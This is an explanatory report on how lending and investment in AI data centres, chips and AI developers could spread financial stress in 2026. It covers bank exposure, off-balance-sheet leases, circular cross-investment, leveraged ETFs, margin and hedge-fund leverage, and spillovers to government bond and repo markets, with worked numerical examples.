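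Banks lend to large technology companies, data-centre developers and the private credit vehicles that finance them. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to these borrowers and to electricity companies, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Most of the borrowers would have to fail for the banks to lose close to that much. When a developer defaults, its own investment absorbs the first losses and the bank's shareholders bear the rest.

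Some banks are passing on this risk. Citi and JPMorgan have reportedly been offering investors portfolios of AI-related loans, and the Spanish bank BBVA was considering a similar deal covering about €500 million of data-centre loans, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). After such a deal, whoever took on the risk bears the loss from a default. That may be a fund or an insurer that had no part in the decision to lend.

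Private credit funds lend directly to developers and data-centre owners, and the funds' investors bear any losses. Faisal reports that some of these funds had become more selective about AI deals by November because they doubted the borrowers' quality.

A hyperscaler can also leave the borrowing to a special purpose vehicle, a separate company whose only business is to own a data centre. Meta financed its $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana this way. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80 per cent of the joint venture, which kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The venture's bonds were rated A+, well within investment grade, and yielded 6.58 per cent. If a vehicle like this runs short of money, its owners take losses first and its bondholders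 next. The hyperscaler owes only what it has promised in its contracts.

The most important of those contracts is the lease. A hyperscaler may sign one before the data centre exists, and the owner then borrows against the promised rent. Under American accounting rules, the lease doesn't appear on the hyperscaler's balance sheet until the building is in use. Until then, an investor who reads only the balance sheet will underestimate what the hyperscaler has to pay. *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability*, a 2026 European Central Bank (ECB) study by Puga and five colleagues, describes such promises as "debt-like in economic terms", Lichtenberg reports.

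Smaller companies often borrow against the chips themselves. If they default, the lender can seize the chips and sell them, but chips lose value quickly. To reassure lenders, chipmakers often guarantee the chips' residual value, which is what they will be worth at a later date. Suppose a lender is owed 50 when the borrower defaults, and the chips sell for 30. If the chipmaker has guaranteed a value of 45, it pays the lender 15, and the lender loses 5 instead of 20. Used chips are likely to be cheap when demand for new ones is weak, so the chipmaker would have to pay out on its guarantees just as its own sales were falling.

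### A data centre with one tenant

Suppose a special purpose vehicle owns a data centre with a single tenant. It has borrowed 100 at 8 per cent, so it owes 8 a year in interest. The tenant pays 10 a year in rent and covers the running costs.

| Case | Rent | Debt payments | Left for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant pays in full | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Rent falls by 20% | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Rent falls by 30% | 7 | 8 | −1 |
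| Full rent, but the loan is renewed at 10.5% | 10 | 10.5 | −0.5 |

The rent initially exceeds the loan payments by a quarter, but a 30 per cent cut in rent would leave the vehicle 1 short, and it would default unless its owners added money. The last row shows that a vehicle can also fail while its tenant pays in full, if it has to renew its loan when interest rates are higher.

After the default, the lenders can sell the data centre. A buyer who wants a return of 8 per cent would pay about 87.5 for a rent of 7, so the lenders would lose 12.5. If buyers wanted 10 per cent, the price would be 70 and the loss 30. Both estimates are favourable to the lenders because they assume that the rent will stay at 7 indefinitely, although the equipment ages.

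A building with ten equal tenants would have to lose three of them to suffer the same 30 per cent cut in rent. With one tenant, the owner's rent depends on a single contract and on whether that tenant can pay. A profitable hyperscaler can't just pay 30 per cent less halfway through a lease, but a tenant that is running out of cash can force the owner to renegotiate, because the alternative may be no rent at all. The lease may also end before the loan does, and the tenant can then leave or demand a lower rent without breaking the contract. The ECB study lists loans that outlast the assets they paid for as one of the similarities to the years before 2008.

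Hyperion shows how companies can divide this risk. When Meta announced the deal in October 2025, it said its leases would initially run for four years, with options to extend them, so it could leave if it no longer needed the data centre. It also promised to pay the venture, up to a cap, if it left during the first 16 years of operation and the site was by then worth less than an agreed amount. Any loss beyond the cap would fall first on the owners and then on the bondholders.

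### "Complex, circular and opaque"

In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It judged that this form of financing and its very rapid growth were increasingly likely to spread stress from one part of the financial system to another.

The financing is complex because many contracts may stand between the person whose savings pay for a data centre and the company that uses it. According to Morningstar, special purpose vehicles often rely on leases, purchase agreements, guarantees and backstops (promises to provide money if another source of funds fails) from hyperscalers. Each contract may be sensible by itself, but a lender has to read all of them, including those it isn't a party to, to work out who would lose what.

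Financing is *circular* when a supplier provides money to a customer, who then spends it on the supplier's products. Faisal reports that the Bank was concerned about Nvidia's backstopping of companies along the AI supply chain, which has prompted talk of a "Bank of Nvidia".

The financing is opaque because so many of the obligations are missing from balance sheets. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, similarly said in a speech on 16 November that complex financing could make it harder for investors to identify who bears the losses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

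Three central banks published totals that month, and newspapers often quoted them as if they measured the same thing. Lichtenberg (2026) reports the Federal Reserve's total in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, and Faisal lists the companies the Bank of England included in its total.

| Central bank | What it counted | Companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Existing debt and off-balance-sheet commitments | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX | Just over $4 trillion |
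| Federal Reserve | Leases not yet begun, take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees | Seven large technology companies | More than $3 trillion |
| ECB | Off-balance-sheet commitments only | Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle | More than $4 trillion |

(In a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for an agreed quantity whether or not it uses it.)

The Federal Reserve's and the Bank's figures are roughly consistent. The seven American companies had more than $800 billion of recorded debt by mid-2026, according to EconoTimes. Adding their other commitments brings the total to about $3.8 trillion. The ECB's total for a comparable measure is higher, which is unsurprising because its list includes two chip companies and an AI developer.

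These totals measure promised payments, not expected losses. A company that signs a 15-year lease at $2 billion a year has promised $30 billion, but it pays over 15 years and gets the use of a data centre in return. Some of the promises may also be between companies on the same list, so that one company's commitment is another's future income. The growth of these commitments is more worrying than their size. They have risen faster than the companies' recorded debt, so anyone who follows only that debt will underestimate how quickly the companies' obligations are growing.

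### How a supplier's investment returns as sales

In November 2025, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a deal that is an example of cross-investment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud service, running on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion.

Anthropic got money and computing power from the deal. Microsoft got a customer for data centres that it might otherwise have hesitated to build, and Nvidia could expect Microsoft to buy more of its chips. If Anthropic took the full $15 billion and spent it all on Microsoft's cloud, the investment would cover half of its commitment. The rest would have to come from customers, other investors or lenders, so the deal was only partly circular.

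Deals like this can also raise valuations. When an investor buys new shares in a private company, the price it pays implies a value for the whole company. Suppose a hyperscaler owns 10 per cent of an AI company worth $100 billion, and a chipmaker then buys shares at a price that values the company at $300 billion. The value of the hyperscaler's stake rises from $10 billion to $30 billion, and the hyperscaler can report a $20 billion gain without selling anything. Alphabet and Amazon have reported income from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic, according to a footnote in the ECB study that Lichtenberg cites.

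The effect on the supplier's own shares can be larger still. In an extreme case, a chipmaker invests 10 in a customer every year, and the customer spends all of it on chips that cost 3 to make. The chipmaker gets its 10 back, so in effect it has exchanged the chips for shares in the customer, but it reports sales of 10 and a profit of 7. If investors pay 20 times earnings and believe that the profit will last, they will value the chipmaker at 140 more than before, all of it based on sales that the chipmaker funds itself. The ECB study concludes that financing by chipmakers can inflate the expected revenues of both companies in such a deal, since the demand they report depends partly on their own financing decisions.

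Suppose the AI company's revenue falls short of expectations. It tries to delay or reduce its computing purchases, and it can raise new money only at a lower valuation. The hyperscaler has unused capacity, so it orders fewer chips. The chipmaker loses sales, and both it and the hyperscalers that own shares in the AI company have to write down their stakes. As their own shares fall, these suppliers become less willing to invest again. The AI company loses an investor when it most needs one, so it has to cut its purchases further.

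In the chipmaker example, the 140 of extra value would disappear, although the chipmaker had spent only 3 a year on making the chips. Cross-investment can therefore hurt share prices much more than it hurts the companies' cash. Buying shares in an AI company may even make a default less likely, since the AI company doesn't have to repay the money and the supplier can't lose more than it invested. Guarantees carry a greater risk of default, because a chipmaker that has guaranteed its customers' debts or the value of their chips must pay when those customers fail, and its own income is probably falling at the same time.

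### Profitable giants and weaker borrowers

Many investors would object that the hyperscalers are among the most profitable companies in the world and have little debt for their size. Bailey made part of this argument in December 2025, when he said that AI companies, unlike those of the dot-com boom, had "positive cash flows" and "are not created on hope", according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. That description fits the biggest hyperscalers but not every AI company, since OpenAI makes large losses. A company that earns tens of billions of dollars a year from advertising or software can write off a disappointing data centre and still pay its lenders.

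The bond market has also been coping with the new debt. Lagarde (2026), the president of the ECB, told two members of the European Parliament in a letter of 6 November that hyperscalers' large bond sales had raised their own borrowing costs in dollars and euros. She wrote that the ECB had found only small and temporary effects on similar companies' bonds, and that euro area investors had absorbed the new bonds smoothly. In a working market, one would expect the companies that borrow the most to face higher borrowing costs, which give them a reason to borrow less.

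But the objection was weaker at the end of 2026 than in 2025. Hyperscalers' free cash flow was falling as they spent more on data centres, and the Bank of England expected AI businesses to need still more outside money in 2027. The recorded debt of more than $800 billion also leaves out most of what the large technology companies have promised to pay. The ECB expects that if their earnings disappointed, debt from the AI buildout would gradually appear on their balance sheets and their credit ratings would worsen, which would make new bonds more expensive to issue.

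Lichtenberg compares this with December 2007, when Citigroup moved $49 billion of assets from off-balance-sheet investment vehicles onto its own balance sheet to prevent downgrades and fire sales. As that case shows, a large company may rescue a vehicle to protect its own reputation. But Citigroup's vehicles depended on constantly renewing short-term loans, and they were in trouble as soon as lenders refused. A data centre financed with long-term bonds can't lose its funding overnight. Its problems would build up as leases ended and loans came due.

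A second objection is that suppliers have always helped their customers to pay. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and aircraft makers sometimes finance airlines. These arrangements are usually harmless because the supplier has many customers, who can use or resell what they bought even if the supplier is in difficulty. In AI, a few companies buy a large share of the chips, and their ability to pay depends on the same expectations about AI that support the supplier's share price. The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s is a closer parallel. Lucent, an American network equipment maker, lent heavily to new telephone companies to buy its products, and lost both the loans and the sales when many of those companies failed. According to 樊, the pace of investment in data centres may soon exceed that of the telecommunications boom.

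The borrowers most likely to default are the companies that have no large older business to support them. One is CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of chips. Its unsecured notes due in 2031 recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar and yielded around 18 per cent, Faisal reports. Safe government bonds yielded about 5 per cent in the autumn, so buyers of the notes were demanding roughly 13 percentage points extra for the risk. If they expected to recover 40 per cent of their money after a default, that extra yield would compensate them for about a one-in-five chance of default each year. Their real estimate is probably lower, because investors also want compensation for uncertainty and for holding notes that may be hard to sell, but a yield this high still means that they consider the company risky.

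CoreWeave's notes are also unsecured, meaning their holders have no claim on particular chips or buildings. This makes the notes riskier than secured debt would be, because if the company failed, lenders with such claims would recover their money first.

The strong and weak borrowers are also each other's customers and suppliers. AI developers rent computing from hyperscalers, which rent some of their data centres from smaller operators. If the developers buy less than planned, a hyperscaler can protect itself by cancelling orders or declining to renew leases. It may still make all its debt payments, while the operator that built a data centre for it is left with debt and no tenant. A hyperscaler's financial strength therefore protects its own bondholders but does much less for its landlords' lenders, unless the lease lasts as long as the loan or the hyperscaler has guaranteed to cover any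 shortfall.

Weaker companies will probably do more of the borrowing. In her letter, Lagarde wrote that AI-related bond issuance was still at an early stage and that she expected a broader range of companies, beyond the hyperscalers, to drive its growth in the coming years.

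## How investors' borrowing can deepen a fall in share prices

Investors who have borrowed to buy shares may have to sell within hours if prices fall, whereas a data centre may take years to default on its loans. Bailey's August letter named leveraged exchange-traded funds (ETFs), momentum strategies and hedge funds as sources of such selling, and many people also borrow directly from their brokers. These investors sell for different reasons and at different speeds, so sales by one group can push prices low enough to trigger sales by another.

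### Leveraged exchange-traded funds

To deliver double the daily return, a twofold fund has to start every day with exposure worth exactly twice its assets. It usually gets this exposure through swaps, contracts in which a bank pays the fund the return on the shares and the fund pays the bank interest. The bank buys the shares to protect itself and sells some when the fund reduces its swap. This affects prices about as much as if the fund had traded the shares itself.

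Suppose a fund that keeps its exposure at twice its assets has $10 billion of assets and $20 billion of exposure. If the index falls by 5 per cent in a day, the fund loses $1 billion, which leaves it with $9 billion of assets and $19 billion of exposure. It then has to sell $1 billion of shares to bring its exposure down to $18 billion, twice its remaining assets.

The same steps work for any fund. If A is the fund's assets at the start of the day, L its multiple and r the day's return on the index, then

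exposure the fund has after the move = L × A × (1 + r)

exposure the fund needs = L × A × (1 + L × r)

trade = exposure needed − exposure held = L(L − 1) × r × A

When r is negative, the trade is a sale. The table shows the formula's results, in billions of dollars, for funds with $10 billion of assets and a 5 per cent fall.

| Fund | Exposure before | Exposure after the fall | Assets after the fall | Exposure needed | Trade |
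|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary index fund (L = 1) | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | None |
| Twofold (L = 2) | 20 | 19 | 9 | 18 | Sells 1 |
| Threefold (L = 3) | 30 | 28.5 | 8.5 | 25.5 | Sells 3 |
| Inverse twofold (L = −2) | −20 | −19 | 11 | −22 | Sells 3 |

A threefold fund has one and a half times the exposure of a twofold fund, but it sells three times as much after the same fall. The last row shows an inverse fund, which bets against the index. It gains when prices fall, and it then has to sell more to enlarge its bet. Inverse funds and ordinary leveraged funds both sell after a fall and buy after a rise, so their trades add together instead of offsetting each other.

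The Bank of England put the assets of leveraged equity ETFs in the United States at around $200 billion in its July 2026 report. If everything they held fell by 5 per cent in a day, they would have to sell about $20 billion of shares if they all had twofold leverage, or $60 billion if they all had threefold leverage. Much of that selling would come shortly before the market closed, because a fund doesn't know the day's return until then. Other traders can estimate these sales, and some will sell earlier in the day and buy back from the funds at the close, which spreads the selling out but also brings some of it forward.

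Customers can offset the sale or make it larger by adding or withdrawing money. If they put $500 million into the twofold fund on the day of the fall, the fund needs another $1 billion of exposure, so it no longer has to sell the $1 billion it was about to sell. If they withdraw $500 million instead, the fund has to sell $2 billion.

If customers withdraw no money, a leveraged fund sells less after each successive fall of the same size, because it has fewer assets. The twofold fund would sell $900 million after a second 5 per cent fall, having started that fall with only $9 billion of assets. It would also buy when prices recovered, so such funds make markets swing more in both directions. If an index falls by 10 per cent and then returns to its starting level, a twofold fund's customers lose 2.2 per cent, because the fund sold at low prices and bought back at higher ones.

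### Margin loans

An investor with a *margin loan* borrows from a broker against shares. An investor who owns shares worth 100 and has borrowed 50 has a stake of 50, or 50 per cent of the shares' value. If the shares fall by 20 per cent, to 80, the loan is still 50, so the stake falls to 30, or 37.5 per cent. To get back to 50 per cent, the investor has to sell shares worth 20 and repay part of the loan, which leaves shares worth 60 and a loan of 30. A twofold fund with assets of 50 would have made the same trade (2 × 1 × 20% × 50 = 20).

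Leveraged funds sell a little after every fall, but investors who borrow from brokers may sell nothing for weeks and then a great deal at once, because brokers usually wait longer before they demand money. In the United States, brokers may lend up to half the price of most shares. After that, the investor's equity, which is the shares' value minus the loan, must stay above 25 per cent of the shares' value, though many brokers set a higher minimum. An investor who started at 50 per cent reaches 25 per cent only after the shares have fallen by a third. If the shares fell by 40 per cent before the broker acted, the investor would have to sell a third of them to get back to the minimum.

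A broker can also raise the minimum when markets become turbulent. If the minimum rose to 40 per cent, the broker would ask the same investor for more money after a fall of only 17 per cent. People who hold shares in a few chip companies reach these limits sooner than those who hold the whole market, since one industry can lose a third of its value while the index loses a tenth.

Margin debt at American brokers exceeded $1 trillion for the first time in June 2025, according to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees them. That was less than 2 per cent of the value of all American shares. The figure excludes some other borrowing against shares, such as loans from private banks to wealthy customers.

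### Momentum strategies

Momentum investors sell according to a rule, whether or not a lender forces them to. One common rule is to rank shares by their returns over the past year and buy those at the top. Another is to hold a share as long as its price is above its average over some past period.

How soon they sell depends on the length of that period. If a share climbs steadily from 100 to 200 over ten months, its average price is 150, and an investor who uses that average will sell only once the share has fallen by a quarter. An investor who uses the last month's average, about 195, will sell after a fall of less than 3 per cent. Selling is therefore more spread out when investors use different rules. The danger is greater when many investors use similar rules or hold the same shares, which is why the Bank warned of "correlated momentum-driven positions" that could make a falling market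 more volatile.

Many hedge funds also bet against the shares that have performed worst. To exit, they sell the past winners and buy back the past losers, so they can lose money on both even when the index hardly moves. Several large funds with similar computer-driven portfolios lost money this way in August 2007. They had borrowed to enlarge their positions, and when one or more began to sell, the others lost money on the same shares and had to sell too.

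By the first half of 2026, chip shares were among the market's best performers. A momentum investor buying recent winners, a retail investor in a triple-leveraged chip fund and a hedge fund expecting high AI profits could all own the same shares for different reasons.

### Hedge funds

Hedge funds borrow from the prime brokerage departments of large banks, which lend them money and shares and handle their trades. In July 2026 the Bank reported that hedge funds' prime brokerage balances in shares were at a record and had grown by around 40 per cent worldwide over the previous year. Market contacts told it that the funds' positions had become more concentrated in particular industries, such as semiconductors.

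A 40 per cent increase in borrowing may not mean that hedge funds were taking more risk for each dollar of their own. A fund that invests $100 of its own money and $100 of debt in shares has a leverage of two. If the shares rise by 20 per cent, they are worth $240, of which $140 is the fund's own. To return to a leverage of two, it has to borrow another $40, which raises its debt by 40 per cent. Part of the increase may therefore reflect rising share prices. But the fund uses the new debt to buy more shares after a rise, as a leveraged ETF does, so it will have more to sell if prices fall.

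However, the Bank had other evidence of rising leverage. British banks had increased their lending to hedge funds against shares, and the funds had increased their positions in equity derivatives, contracts whose value depends on share prices. The derivatives data include only funds managed or domiciled in the UK. Bailey told the Treasury Committee on 14 July that leverage had grown in recent months among hedge funds that buy shares and in ETFs (*Oral evidence*, 2026). He connected this to the banks, which ultimately provide liquidity to these markets.

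Hedge funds often sell before a lender tells them to, because they limit how much they could lose on a bad day. If a fund is willing to lose $10 million on a bad day, and its shares usually fall by 2 per cent on such a day, it can hold $500 million of them. If volatility doubles, so that the usual fall is 4 per cent, it can hold only $250 million. It then has to sell half its shares even if it hasn't lost any money, and its sales may add to the volatility that other funds measure.

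A hedge fund's lenders can also lose money. Archegos, an American investment firm, built up huge positions in a few companies' shares through swaps with several banks, none of which could see how much it had borrowed from the others. When some of the shares fell in March 2021, Archegos could not pay what it owed the banks, and they rushed to sell the shares. Together the banks lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse.

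### How one sale leads to another

A simple sum shows how forced selling builds up. Bad news justifies a fall of s per cent. For each percentage point that prices fall, leveraged investors have to sell enough to push them down by another f points. Those sales cause further sales, and the total fall is

s + f × s + f² × s + … = s / (1 − f)

| Further fall caused by each point of decline (f) | Total fall after news that justifies 5% |
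|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 6.25% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 25% |

Raising f from 0.2 to 0.5 adds less than 4 percentage points to the fall, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 15. Investors' borrowing can therefore grow for years with little visible effect and then turn ordinary bad news into a crash. If f reached 1, the fall would continue until new buyers arrived or the borrowers had nothing left to sell.

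Nobody can measure f in advance. It depends on how much investors have borrowed and on how many others have cash and are willing to buy, and it changes during a fall. Lower share prices attract buyers, which reduces f, but a fall deep enough to reach the limits on margin loans adds new sellers, which increases it.

Forced sales push prices down further when investors' holdings are concentrated, because the same sales fall on fewer companies' shares. A fund that has to sell $3 billion of shares sells an average of $6 million per company if it owns 500 companies, but $300 million per company if it owns ten chipmakers. The investors who know those chipmakers best, and would normally buy, probably own the shares already and are losing money too. Some leveraged investors will instead raise cash by selling other companies' shares, which spreads the fall to companies that have nothing to do with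 AI.

### The falls of summer and autumn 2026

In August, Bailey cited recent weeks as evidence that leverage can deepen a fall in share prices. Chip shares had almost doubled between January and late June, then dropped sharply over the summer.

The assets of leveraged chip funds in the United States also rose and then fell. They nearly tripled between the last week of March and their peak in June, according to *美国杠杆半导体ETF资产规模从峰值暴跌630亿美元，创4月以来最大回撤*, a note on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. By 20 July they had fallen by $63 billion, to $100 billion, which was still five times their January 2023 level.

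The funds' assets had fallen by 39 per cent. If customers neither added nor withdrew money, that implies a fall in chip shares of roughly 20 per cent for twofold funds, or 14 per cent for threefold funds. As the first table implies, a twofold fund sells a dollar of shares for every dollar it loses, and a threefold fund sells two. Losses of $63 billion would therefore have led to sales of roughly $63 billion to $126 billion.

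That estimate may be too high. A peak of $163 billion for chip funds alone is hard to reconcile with the Bank's figure of around $200 billion for all leveraged equity ETFs in the United States, since several large funds in that total follow broader indices. The site may have counted the funds' exposure, including what they had borrowed. In that case the funds, which are owned mainly by the public, would still have sold roughly $30 billion to $40 billion of chip shares while prices were falling.

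By 29 July, Hindustan Times' *Why leverage turned the AI chip sell-off into a market rout* (2026) had attributed part of investors' losses worldwide to leveraged ETFs, margin calls (lenders' demands for more cash or security) and forced selling. Hedge funds probably sold too, because many held chip shares by June, but the size of their sales is unknown.

The broader market recovered. The S&P 500 had been at roughly 7,500 in late June, judging by the Bank's statement that it had gained around 10 per cent since December. It stood at 7,573 on 3 November, according to the British site Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026), little changed from June. In one week of the same month, companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value, though they soon regained part of it.

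In its report of 26 November, the Bank of England blamed part of the volatility on uncertainty about how fast data centres would be built and how much AI investment would add to earnings. It also found that weaknesses it had identified earlier had amplified some market moves, although there had been little spillover between markets and the UK financial system had been resilient. This only partly supports Bailey's claim, because the finding covers several kinds of market and one of its clearest examples comes from French government bonds. The Bank also didn't say how much smaller the falls in shares would have been without leverage.

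Such an estimate is difficult because nobody can observe how prices would have moved without the forced sales. A rebound is one clue, because a share price that forced sales have pushed too low should recover once the selling stops and bargain hunters buy, whereas a fall caused by bad news alone has no particular reason to reverse. The sell-off of summer 2024 is a good example, and the Bank had compared the conditions before it with those of June 2026. On 5 August 2024 Japan's Nikkei index fell by 12 per cent as investors who had borrowed yen sold other assets to repay their loans. It rose by 10 per cent the next day. The recoveries of 2026 are also consistent with forced selling, but they took longer, and better news about AI profits could explain them equally well.

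### Small funds and returning buyers

IBTimes UK's *Andrew Bailey Warns G20 That Retail Investors Buying Leveraged ETFs Could Worsen* (2026) points out that leveraged funds make up little of the American market, and many investors would say they are too small to matter. The Bank puts them at $200 billion, compared with about $15 trillion for ordinary equity ETFs.

Glow (2026) replied to Bailey in *Friday Facts*, a column for the data company LSEG. Leveraged ETFs had $230 billion of assets worldwide, about 1 per cent of the money in all ETFs. In the first seven months of 2026, investors put $15.3 billion more into them than they withdrew, also about 1 per cent of the total for all ETFs. Glow saw no significant increase in their use but thought Bailey's warning "in general justified", because investors might sell the funds in large amounts after a major shock.

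Glow's figures show that the public had not rushed into leveraged funds, which is evidence against some of the more alarmed reports. But the amount a fund has to sell when prices fall depends on its assets, whether they came from new customers or from rising prices. A fund that has doubled in size because share prices rose has to sell twice as much after the same percentage fall. By Glow's count, leveraged funds' share of all ETF assets rose from 0.94 per cent at the end of March to 1.32 per cent in June, which were the lowest and highest levels in three years.

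The comparison with ordinary ETFs is also less reassuring than it looks, because an ordinary index fund doesn't have to trade when prices move, as the first row of the table shows, so its size is little guide to who will buy. It is better to compare leveraged funds' sales with the day's total trading in American shares, which is normally several hundred billion dollars. The market could probably absorb $20 billion of these sales if they were spread across hundreds of companies, but much less easily if they were all chip shares sold in the last half-hour. Leveraged funds alone are unlikely to cause a crash in the whole market, but they can plausibly make a bad day for chip shares much worse.

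Hedge funds and margin borrowers deserve more of the attention that leveraged ETFs received in September, because they have more money at stake and their lenders can also lose money. Bailey's letter raised concerns about funds' borrowing, and the ECB also warned in its November review that rising leverage and withdrawals could expose liquidity weaknesses in investment funds.

The better objection is that buyers return. Prices fell several times in 2026, and each time enough people bought shares to stop the fall, which suggests that f was well below 1. The swings did little lasting harm to investors without debt, but borrowers could lose money even after a full recovery. The margin investor who sold 20 of shares after the 20 per cent fall had 60 of shares left. When prices returned to their old level, those shares were worth 75. Subtracting the remaining loan of 30 left the investor with 45,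 compared with 50 at the start.

Buyers came back in 2026 while AI companies were still reporting strong growth, and before the broad market had fallen far enough to reach most margin borrowers' limits. The Bank's scenario, in which American shares fall 45 per cent over six quarters, would be a much harder test. An investor who began with shares worth 100 and a loan of 50 would end with shares worth 55, and would have fallen below the 25 per cent minimum long before then. Many borrowers would have time to reduce their debts during such a slow fall, but they would do so by selling shares.

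## How a fall could spread to bonds, private credit and other countries

Investors who have to raise cash sell whatever they can sell quickly at a fair price, which is often not the shares that caused the loss. A hedge fund that has lost money on chipmakers may sell government bonds, and a wealthy family may withdraw its money from a private credit fund that lends to dental clinics. Government bonds and private credit were the first two weaknesses Bailey listed in August.

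### Why government bonds may not be a refuge

Investors usually buy government bonds when shares fall. After the dot-com bubble burst, the yield on ten-year American government bonds, or Treasuries, fell from more than 6 per cent in early 2000 to less than 4 per cent in the autumn of 2002. People who owned both shares and bonds recovered some of their losses, and borrowing became cheaper. If this happened again after a fall in AI shares, bonds would reduce the damage rather than spread it.

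Bonds offer investors little protection from falling shares when inflation is high. In 2022 rising inflation pushed up interest rates, and shares and bonds fell together. In April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs, investors sold American shares, Treasuries and the dollar at the same time. The IMF warned in its October 2025 *Global Financial Stability Report* that such unusual joint falls could make an abrupt correction worse. In 2026 higher energy prices were raising inflation again, and by November major central banks were tightening monetary policy, according to the ECB.

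Governments worldwide are also issuing debt at historically high levels, as the Bank of England reported in July. In the nine months to June 2026, the American government spent $5.5 trillion and collected $4.2 trillion. The US Treasury (2026) expected to add $739 billion to its debt to private investors between July and September, and another $628 billion by the end of the year.

Governments around the world are issuing a larger share of their new debt at short maturities, so higher interest rates raise their interest costs sooner. If a government owes 100 per cent of its country's annual output (GDP) and interest rates rise by 2 percentage points, replacing the debt that comes due in the first year adds 0.2 per cent of GDP to its annual interest bill if a tenth of the debt matures that year, and about 0.7 per cent if a third does.

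Hopes for AI also support government bonds. The Bank of England reported that investors expected AI to raise growth and so make public debt easier to sustain. If a government owes 100 per cent of GDP and growth is one percentage point a year lower than expected, its debt after a decade will be about 10 percentage points of GDP higher than expected, other things being equal. Bad news about AI could therefore lower the prices of shares and government bonds at the same time. But weaker growth also tends to lower interest rates, which raises bond prices, so bonds could rise or fall overall.

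More buyers of US Treasuries are using borrowed money. Foreign demand has weakened, and the American government relies more on domestic investment funds and leveraged investors, according to Oxford Economics' *US Treasury demand is holding but the buyer base is shifting*. Hedge funds held a record 7 per cent of the roughly $30 trillion Treasury market at the end of 2025, or about $2.1 trillion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Bank of England's Breeden Warned Hedge Funds' Growing Bond-Market Role Raises Spillover* (2026). The article also quotes Breeden's description of hedge funds in these markets as "price-sensitive, leveraged, international". Unlike an insurer that buys a 30-year bond to pay pensions in 30 years, a hedge fund that has borrowed nearly the whole price of the bond can't ignore a week of falling prices.

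In October the IMF warned that government debt, AI companies' competition for capital and hedge funds' leverage could together cause a disorderly rise in bond yields (Randall, 2026, *IMF warns bond yields face disorderly spike on debt and AI risks*).

### Repo, haircuts and the sale of bonds

Hedge funds pay for many of their government bonds with repo. A fund sells a bond to a lender and agrees to buy it back, often the next day, for slightly more. In effect, this is a loan with the bond as security, and the fund has to keep renewing it for as long as it wants to hold the bond. The lender protects itself by lending a little less than the bond is worth. The difference, as a percentage of the bond's value, is the *haircut*, and the fund has to cover it with its own money:

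bonds the fund can hold = its own money / haircut

At a haircut of 2 per cent, a fund with $2 of its own money can borrow $98 and hold $100 of bonds. If lenders raise the haircut to 4 per cent, it can hold only $50 of bonds, so it has to sell half of them even though their price hasn't changed.

| Case | Own money | Haircut | Bonds it can hold | Bonds it has to sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 2% | 100 | 0 |
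| Lenders double the haircut | 2 | 4% | 50 | 50 |
| Bond prices fall by 1% | 1 | 2% | 50 | 49 |
| Both happen | 1 | 4% | 25 | 74 |

If prices fall 1 per cent, the fund loses 1, half its own money. Lenders are most likely to raise haircuts when prices are swinging, so the last row is the most worrying case.

Many funds use the *basis trade* to avoid most of the risk of falling bond prices. They buy Treasuries with money borrowed through repo and sell Treasury futures, which are contracts to deliver such bonds later at a fixed price. If bond prices fall, the fund gains about as much on the futures as it loses on the bonds. It profits from a small gap between the two prices. If the gap is 0.1 per cent, a fund that buys 100 of bonds with 2 of its own money earns 0.1 before costs. That is a 5 per cent return on its own money, which is why funds borrow so much for this trade.

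The basis trade is still vulnerable to higher haircuts and to the larger cash deposits that futures exchanges demand in turbulent markets. A fund forced to close its position sells bonds and buys back futures, which widens the price gap and causes losses for every other fund with the same trade. The IMF's *Online Annex 1.1 Basis Trade Profitability* (2026) warns that such an unwinding and trouble in the repo market could make each other worse. Hedge funds sold large amounts of Treasuries in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and the Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of Treasuries within about five weeks to calm the market.

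The most direct link between AI shares and government bonds is that some funds own both. *IMF paper warns of hedge fund risks* (Peck, 2026) reports that hedge funds invest borrowed money in AI shares as well as Treasuries. Their gross assets, which include what they bought with borrowed money, rose from $3.9 trillion in early 2013 to $12.6 trillion in early 2026. According to Morningstar, the Bank of England wrote in November that losses on shares in a more severe shock could lead global investors to reduce their leverage elsewhere, including in government bonds.

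Hedge funds also connect one country's bonds with another's. In November 2025 they had borrowed a record sum of nearly £100 billion through repo against British government bonds, or gilts. A small number of mostly American-managed funds accounted for most of this borrowing, according to Insurance Journal (2025). If these funds lose money in New York, they may sell gilts in London. City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets* reports the Bank's concern that forced sales would amplify the first fall in prices and could set off further selling. The ECB has a similar concern about global hedge funds in European government bonds, according to Hedgeweek's *ECB warns hedge funds could amplify European sovereign debt volatility*.

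A fall in government bond prices affects other borrowers too, because banks, pension funds and traders use these bonds as collateral for loans and derivatives. Vamvakidis and Wu point out that higher yields reduce the value of this collateral. Borrowers may then have to provide more of it or sell assets.

### American and French bonds under strain in 2026

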